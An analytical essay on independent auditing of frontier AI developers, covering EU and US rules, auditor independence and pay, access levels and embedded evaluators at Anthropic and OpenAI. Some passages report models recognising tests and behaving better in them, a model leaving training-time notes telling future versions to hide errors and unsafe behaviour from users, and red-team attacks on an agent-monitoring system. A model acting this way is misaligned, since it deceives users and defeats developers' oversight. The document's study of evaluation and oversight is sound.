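The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) offers providers of models with systemic risk one way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to the company's own tests.

The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model. The second is when the company searched early and still could not find a qualified evaluator, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while good evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company that dislikes scrutiny a reason to search half-heartedly.

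The outside evaluator examines the risk itself, which a compliance auditor does not have to do. But the company still judges whether the risk is acceptable, so the evaluation is only part of a safety audit.

Signing the code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must still meet its duties under the Act, and it can try to persuade the AI Office that it has done so without an outside evaluator. The Commission already asked about outside evaluations in its August requests.

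### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company would have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and a board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally binding and provides for no penalties or supervising agency, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*.

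According to CNA (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim to" meet by 31 January to review compliance.

An auditor could start work a month before the minimum standards exist. Even after they exist, the auditor checks whether the controls operate as the company intends. This is a compliance audit, and its report is private. The signatories also plan to set standards together, which may raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

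### Whether an audit changes anything

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

The American texts largely support her view. In Illinois the attorney general can sue a company for deviating from its framework, so an audit that finds a deviation can have consequences. But if the auditor recommends a stricter framework, the company can refuse without being fined. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to respond to the verifier's recommendations, but it sets no specific fine for rejecting them and leaves the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory. Fathom (2026),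 a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

The accord contains the plainest promise to fix problems, but nobody can enforce it. The board committee is to ensure that "any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The American AI Security Act is firmer because it would generally require a developer to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

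There is still a reasonable case for starting with a light duty. A compliance audit is cheaper, and King compares it to checking that a student has answered the essay question, which takes much less work than judging the argument. He would therefore spare smaller developers the full assessment. A compliance audit also relies less on the science of AI evaluation, which is still young. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. If a law made companies obey every recommendation, they would have to make changes even when the auditor was wrong.

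Ziosi and colleagues add that governments may entrench bad rules if they act before they have enough evidence, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for it. Light duties can produce the evidence for better rules. This argument is convincing for the first few years, if somebody uses the evidence to tighten the rules. Minimum requirements for frameworks, as in the FRONTIER Act, would be a modest first step because they would stop a company from passing its audit by promising very little.

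## Who is qualified to audit, and who pays

An auditor of frontier models needs competence, independence and authority. Competent auditors have the skills to find faults, and independent ones can report them without risking their income. Authority is a recognised right to audit and have the result accepted, and it can come from a statute, a licence or a contract. An auditor can easily have some of these three qualities and lack the others. A university laboratory may have excellent researchers and take no money from AI companies, yet no company has to let it audit their models. A large accounting firm could get onto a state register without employing anyone who has trained a model.

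### The skills a team needs

A full audit of a frontier company takes more kinds of expertise than one person has. The team needs at least:

- machine-learning engineers, who can run the model with good tools and get its best performance out of it
- specialists in hacking, biology or chemistry, who can judge whether an answer would really help an attacker
- statisticians, who can tell a real change in a model's behaviour from chance
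- information-security staff, who can check whether an intruder could steal the weights
- experienced auditors of organisations, who can interview staff and notice when a procedure exists only on paper
- lawyers and experts on discrimination or privacy, if the audit covers ethical breaches.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, sets a stricter requirement. He told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, and that a role without a match can't be audited. This is plausible for a safety audit, because someone who has never prepared training data may not know which shortcuts people take with it, or what to ask the person who prepared it. One auditor can cover several roles, so the audit team can be smaller than the development team. But the rule goes too far for a compliance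 audit, because an auditor doesn't need to be able to build a model to check that the company ran the 200 hacking tasks it promised.

Even a loose version of Chiodo's rule would strain the supply of auditors. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). If an audit took 20 specialists three months, METR's staff could form two teams and complete eight audits a year, provided they did nothing else. Assessing six companies every six months, the interval in the FRONTIER Act, would require twelve audits a year. Other evaluators could share the work, but they are small too. Vals AI, a start-up that tests models on tasks from particular industries, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year.

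The need for security clearances, which Gottheimer says outside organisations lack, further reduces the supply of auditors. In the United States, clearances generally go only to citizens, which rules out many good researchers. But most of an audit does not need classified information, so a few cleared specialists could handle the part that does while their colleagues did the rest.

Even skilled auditors are limited by immature methods. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Each step from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation in the results. This makes auditors hard to license, because AI auditing, unlike accounting, has few settled rules to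 test them on.

### California's two tiers

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register, and SB 813, which lets them apply for a higher status. According to Mondaq (2026), California is the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The law defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. That probably includes audits of whether a developer follows the framework that SB 53 requires, but probably not purely scientific tests of a model's abilities. Some of the most informative work on frontier models may therefore fall outside the register.

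To register, an auditor gives the state its business details, any certifications, a list of the laws it audits under and a description of its services. It also files a standard operating procedure, which must name the standards it uses and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), then sets these rules for the audits:

- **Conflicts of interest.** An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie. Auditors also may not examine systems or controls that they designed or ran for the company.
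- **Former employees.** An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if that person worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- **Future employees.** Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.
- **Reports.** The auditor gives the company a signed report, which must list anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access.
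- **Records.** The auditor keeps the report and the evidence behind it for at least ten years.

Earlier drafts of the law barred auditors from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law weakened this rule, so an auditor can start negotiating a salary with the company within days of finishing the audit. An auditor who hopes to do that has a reason to avoid displeasing the company during the audit.

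Registration is also weak evidence of competence. The law requires auditors to assign teams with the necessary expertise, but it does not require anyone to test that expertise before the audit. The state may investigate complaints and remove auditors who break the rules. Its website must state that registration is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants can meet the law's independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards. Those standards are much more developed than any in AI auditing, but they were written mainly for accountants' work.

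SB 813 comes closer to accreditation, in which a recognised body judges whether an auditor is competent. Auditors may apply to become independent verification organisations, and the state considers their technical staff, methods and independence. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the result may not affect whether or how much they are paid. They must report every year to the state and the legislature on their methods and on funding changes relevant to their independence. The state must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations on grounds that include conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

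Neither law requires companies to be audited, although Illinois will require audits from 2028. SB 813 gives companies a reason to volunteer. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A company that wants this protection will prefer an auditor who meets the standard and finds little, so the incentive could increase the number of audits without making them stricter.

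Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moves the deadline for publishing the criteria for verification organisations from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the opening of the auditor register from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029, so registration will be voluntary for the first 13 months.

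The order also told officials to recommend, by 16 November 2026, whether California should go further. The options included placing verification organisations inside every large frontier developer and requiring independent checks of the safety frameworks that developers file. Either would require companies to use the recognised auditors. According to CNBC, Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using verification organisations.

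### How the EU would grade evaluators

The EU's AI Office is working on a scoring system instead of a register. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, where experts from 19 organisations commented. It published a report in October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office wants to score evaluators on qualification and independence. Evaluators should know the subject of the risk, be skilled at evaluating models and be free of managerial, financial or operational influence from the provider. The report gives the office's current views, which may change.

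A score suits a young field better than a yes-or-no rule. Suppose an evaluator has excellent biologists but gets a third of its income from the company it is testing. Officials running a register would have to admit or exclude it, but with a score they could use its findings and give them less weight, or ask a second evaluator to repeat the most important test. Published criteria would also make it easier to check a company's claim, under the EU's code, that it could not find a qualified evaluator. However, a single total can hide a serious weakness, such as a conflict of interest offset by a high mark for biology. Separate minimum scores for qualification and independence would prevent this.

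The scores would also have no direct effect on who hires the evaluator. Under the code, the company normally does.

### Why the payer matters

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a more lenient one. If it tends to renew the contracts of auditors who find little, those auditors will grow and stricter ones will lose business, even if nobody is bribed and every auditor is sincere.

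Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year in profit from one client and expects to keep the client for five more years, so $5 million is at stake. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it costs the auditor $2 million on average. If an inspector re-checks one audit in five and always catches a false report, the fine would have to exceed $10 million to make honesty the better choice, because the auditor would pay it only one time in five. If the client had no say in choosing its auditor, a harsh report would cost the auditor nothing, and even a small fine would be enough.

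The best-known example of an auditor's conflict of interest is from accounting. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts this case and lists other ties that could make an AI assessor lenient, such as relying on one company for most of its contracts, holding shares in the company or hoping for a job there. Shares are a particular problem in AI because many qualified people used to work for the developers and often cannot sell their shares for some time after leaving. California's 12-month bar would not remove this tie. Its general rule on financial interests might, but that rule applies to the auditor, and the law does not specify whether one employee's shares count as the firm's interest.

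### The experiment in Gujarat

Enron is a single case, and a dishonest firm might have cheated under any system of payment. Better evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have annual pollution audits, and the plants chose and paid the auditors.

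The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed the audits there in four ways:

1. The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
2. The auditor got a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent technicians measured a random 20% of the readings again.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended partly on how accurate the readings were.

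The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% of them exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. The plants also polluted less, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most.

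Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. They evidently already knew how to take a correct reading, so more training would not have solved the problem. But the new system combined several changes, and the experiment cannot cleanly separate their effects, so it is unclear from this experiment whether pooled pay would have worked without the re-checks.

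The lesson about incentives should carry over to AI, since an AI auditor who depends on one client has the same reason to please it, though the size of the effect may differ. A technician can measure the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. But two honest teams can test the same AI model and reach different conclusions because one used better prompts, and there is often no agreed limit to compare either result with. An AI auditor who wants to please a client can also run a slightly easier test, which is much harder to detect than an invented number.

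The drop in pollution also depended on a regulator that plants had reason to fear. An accurate report on an AI company may achieve less if no official can act on it. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do roughly the same job, whereas there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, and evaluators specialise in different things.

### Who pays at present

Some evaluators refuse payment from the companies they assess. METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, including its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. CNBC reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Companies do give it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text by which they bill customers. This is a weaker tie than a fee, but a company could still punish an unwelcome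 report by withdrawing access.

Other evaluators are businesses. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August. Anthropic is paying for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. Anthropic said it was funding the work because it was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". METR and other non-profits are discussing trials of embedded evaluation at Anthropic, which they would fund themselves.

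Donations avoid the worst conflict of interest, but donors can lose interest, and a large donor may have views about what METR should study. The donations are also small compared with the tens of billions of dollars the companies have raised. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence depends on more than who pays for one audit, because an auditor also has to consider whether an unfavourable report will make its business "dry up".

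### Ways to weaken the tie

Pooled funding is the most direct remedy. Each company pays into a common fund, and somebody else uses the money to hire auditors. The German inspection associations known as TÜV are a precedent. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. An insurer has good reason to find a faulty boiler, since it pays if the boiler explodes.

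For AI, a levy fixed by law would be safer than a voluntary pool, which companies could threaten to leave after a harsh report. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise $10 million a year from a company with revenue of $20 billion, as much as CAISSI's annual budget. CAISSI's recent history suggests that the body spending the money would need protection from the government as well as from the companies.

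Pooled pay does little good if a company can still pick the auditor it expects to be lenient. Random assignment would prevent this, but only auditors qualified for the particular job should be eligible, or a biology audit might go to a team of hacking experts. Random assignment can't work if only one team is qualified. Companies would also want to object to an auditor with a specific conflict of interest, such as consulting work for a rival, and this would be reasonable if a third party decided each objection. Learning a company's systems takes months, so an assignment could last two or three years. The company could not end it early or renew it.

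Cooling-off periods deal with jobs rather than fees, by making people wait before they move between a company and its auditor. They are easy to write into law, but in a field this small they can exclude much of the needed expertise, since the people who know a developer's systems best are often its recent employees. California's bar is fairly narrow, so a former employee could still audit a part of the company where she never worked. California dropped the waiting period after the audit, which would have been more useful because it would deprive auditors of less expertise and remove the hope of a quick job offer.

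The remaining remedy is a public overseer of the auditors. Brundage and colleagues take as their model the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. That board inspects audit firms regularly, without waiting for a complaint. California's agency relies on complaints, so it will have less information. A company that receives a lenient report is unlikely to complain about it, although the law protects the auditor's employees if they complain.

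Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that without government oversight evaluators could become dependent on large AI companies and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, which provides for licensed verifiers. The threat of losing a licence works only if officials can tell when a verifier is rubber-stamping, so they would have to repeat some of the tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat. Oversight also doesn't change who pays. Listed companies in the United States still pay their own auditors, more than twenty years after Enron.

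An overseer of AI audits would need inspectors at least as skilled as the auditors, and would have to recruit them from the same few hundred people. It would also need standards to inspect against, which will take years to develop. Pooled pay and assigned auditors depend less on settled standards, so governments could introduce them first.

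## What auditors are allowed to see and publish

Even a skilled, independent auditor depends on what the company shows her. Before the work starts, she and the company agree on what she may inspect, whom she may question and how much she may publish. Brundage and colleagues note that companies usually set these terms in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that companies can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. More of these terms became public in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff.

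### What each kind of access makes checkable

An auditor with only an ordinary customer's account can still check what customers get, such as whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, or whether it rates the same job application differently under a man's name and a woman's. But she sees only the combined effect of the model, its instructions and the filters around it, so she can't tell which of them produced a refusal. The company may also change the product during her test.

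Black-box access through a programming interface lets an auditor send prompts automatically. The company can also keep the checkpoint fixed and give her access before release. Google DeepMind gave outside testers a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks on these terms, according to a discussion under *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. Automation lets auditors measure rare failures. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 conversations, an auditor needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. She also needs time to design and repeat the tests. Companies have given some reviewers less than a week before release and others more than 20 working days.

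The Gemini testers could also turn the safety filters down or off. This helps separate what a model can do from what the company lets it do. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 2 of 100 dangerous requests with the filter on and to 70 with the filter off. The model has the knowledge, so public safety depends on the filter, and the auditor should spend her remaining time attacking it. If the figure stays at 2 without the filter, either the model lacks the knowledge or its training makes it refuse, and she needs a version without that training to find out which. OpenAI has given Britain's AISI versions of its models with some protections lifted, and access to the chain of thought and internal policy documents, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

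With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and the activity inside the network. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes what this adds. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt will push the model towards a forbidden answer, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. The auditor can also check the network's activity for signs of computation that doesn't appear in the model's output, and can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether an ability that earlier training suppressed comes back.

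Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise argue that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that looks for deception in advanced models, thinks this need is growing because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. But researchers understand so little of what goes on inside a large model that a suspicious pattern in white-box evidence is often only a reason to investigate further.

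The weights also don't record how the company trained the model or what its managers knew when they released it. To learn that, an auditor needs training data, logs, internal documents and conversations with staff, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. A training log can show that the company rewarded a bad behaviour by mistake, and internal test results can show that a published score was the best of five attempts. This information also improves ordinary tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access to ChatGPT Agent helped the American testing centre understand how the system was built before the centre's team attacked the released version.

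When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The documents included a review of the same report by Anthropic's stress-testing team, a draft that METR could not have obtained by prompting a model.

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors must disclose what access they had. Finding no problems is much weaker evidence that none exist if the auditors spent a week prompting the model than if they had three months of access to its weights, logs and engineers.

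### Why companies hold back, and what remains on trust

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model, and a competitor could save a lot of money by learning how a rival trained it. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, although METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

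*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also need to keep some test questions secret from the developer. A company that has seen the questions can train its model to answer them, and the test then measures very little. A good arrangement therefore protects the evaluator's questions from the company as well as keeping the company's secrets from the public.

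Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other fields, such as letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. This makes leaks less likely, but an auditor who works on the company's computers may find it harder to keep her questions secret from the company.

The four levels on which Brundage and colleagues grade audits are called AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

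- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and her conclusions mainly concern the properties of a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives her more non-public information, so she depends less on the company's statements. She also looks at risks across the company as a whole.
- **AAL-3** leaves fewer assumptions unchecked and covers more of the company's systems, processes and risks.
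- **AAL-4** lets her rule out any deception by the company that is large enough to matter.

For now, they recommend AAL-1 across frontier AI, and they want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so they want companies and governments to fund research and trials that would make those levels possible.

Suppose a company claims it tested its latest model for hacking ability and found nothing alarming. An AAL-1 auditor might repeat the tests on the model the company gives her, but she would largely have to trust the company that it is the model in use. An AAL-2 auditor might compare the claim with internal records and question the staff who ran the tests. To reach AAL-4, she would also have to rule out that the company had falsified the records or hidden a more dangerous model on other computers. Nobody yet knows how to do that at a company with hundreds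 of thousands of chips.

### Why a test of the finished model comes late

Outside audits have usually taken place after training and shortly before release, as El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad* explains. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should assess the training run itself. It is most concerned about scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims and hides them from its developers.

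A scheming model that recognises a test can behave well during it, so a good result from the final checkpoint doesn't rule out scheming. Training records provide separate evidence by showing which behaviours earned a reward, and an auditor can question earlier checkpoints to find out when a suspicious behaviour first appeared. In a case OpenAI published, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An auditor who saw only the finished model could easily have missed how this began.

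Late tests also miss harm from internal use, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. METR had warned in January 2025 that, for this reason, testing before release was not enough.

Apollo concedes that outsiders understand a training run much less well than the people who designed it, but argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that one outside team can develop those skills and use them at several companies. This would work only if outside assessment of training became normal, since a single cooperative company could not sustain such a team. Apollo also thinks an outsider can ease the worry about secrecy by reading the sensitive records and publishing only the conclusion. Apollo has a financial interest in this argument because it sells such assessments, but the case of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that it is right about the evidence.

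Continuous access to training would be expensive, and UK AISI describes a cheaper schedule. Testers would return when a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks, after a major update such as a new tool, and when outside research gives users new ways to bring out a model's abilities. Auditors would catch many changes in what a model can do this way, but they would probably learn less about why it behaves as it does.

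### From secret findings to Anthropic's three tiers

According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. METR asked people not to call this work auditing.

By 2026 METR could publish much more, although companies kept a good deal of control. Under the terms of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could withdraw at any time and redact non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to get their approval.

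OpenAI tried a closer arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack its system for monitoring its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own authority, so readers could not be sure whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

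Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which it announced on 15 October, is more open. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on such risks. The six work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see their work.

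Evaluators do not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question about risk depends on them.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text.

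METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, under redaction rules similar to METR's, but do not get employee-like access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the bottom tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it broader rights afterwards.

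A company can reasonably give new partners less access until it learns whether they can keep secrets. But outsiders should give a favourable report from the bottom tier little weight, since Anthropic could have stopped an unfavourable one.

Anthropic did not offer these terms at first. Reuters reported in the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access.

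### OpenAI's four agreements

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November are narrower. OpenAI said that they also support its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Four organisations have different tasks:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded subversion (covert work against the developers' intentions), whether tests can provoke it, whether models attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
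- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which an algorithm rewards the model for success at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. It also intends to assess OpenAI's monitoring systems.
- **Transluce** will examine whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough. In 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide on a release.
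- **Goodfire** will study the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems.

Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's task resembles contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but it has little to do with judging whether the company meets a standard. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire, while METR and Transluce take no fee but may accept computing credits.

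Apollo has published its terms in the most detail. Its staff can examine relevant code, data sets and training records, and can query intermediate checkpoints, but only for the claims, models and periods agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

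Apollo will publish two reports, with a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may redact confidential information, which can include the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its findings.

Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks in October and OpenAI refuses to attest to this, Apollo can search the logs. If the logs are inconclusive, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to attest to something and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish evidence that exists only in people's memories.

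OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots."

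OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners, but he concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right, because METR's team at Anthropic can follow an unexpected lead from one part of the company to another, while Apollo at OpenAI would first have to show that the lead concerned one of its agreed questions. Even so, OpenAI has opened its training records and earlier checkpoints to outsiders, as Apollo had wanted.

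### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who rely on interviews need employees to feel safe talking to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked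 intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT staff to remove it.

OpenAI said all three fired employees had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company said the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator, and a research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

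Outsiders can't tell which account is true. OpenAI has not published its evidence, possibly for legal or privacy reasons, and the researchers can't easily disprove an accusation that lacks details. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees cautious, because engineers who don't know what Korbak allegedly did wrong can't tell what to avoid.

The three had asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning and support open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Their letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also urged the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The list of approved employees in Apollo's agreement makes the rules clearer, but it also makes it harder for a worried employee who isn't on the list to talk to an evaluator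 in confidence.

### Objections to embedded evaluators

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reports, training documents and test results. He would treat its findings as pilot results, but would still rather have the six researchers there than not. His estimate of the workload is plausible, and Anthropic could not easily fix the problem by inviting more of METR's staff, since six is already more than a tenth of them.

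A small team can still do useful work if it is allowed to open any file. Financial auditors check samples too, and a company that can't predict the sample has a reason to keep all its records accurate. METR's broad access at Anthropic has this advantage. Apollo's narrower task suits six people better, but OpenAI knows in advance which models and periods they will examine.

People who share an office may also become friends and judge each other leniently. Critics including David Sacks doubt that METR was independent of Anthropic to begin with, because both have roots in the same AI safety movement. But METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and it has publicly criticized Anthropic's work. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought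 that Anthropic had inferred too much from a small, poorly framed survey.

But METR wrote that review before its team began working at Anthropic, so it does not show how the six evaluators will behave after a year alongside Anthropic's staff. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Krell points out that banks get larger teams with rotating staff. Rotation would make close friendships less likely, but each new evaluator would need time to learn Anthropic's systems. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

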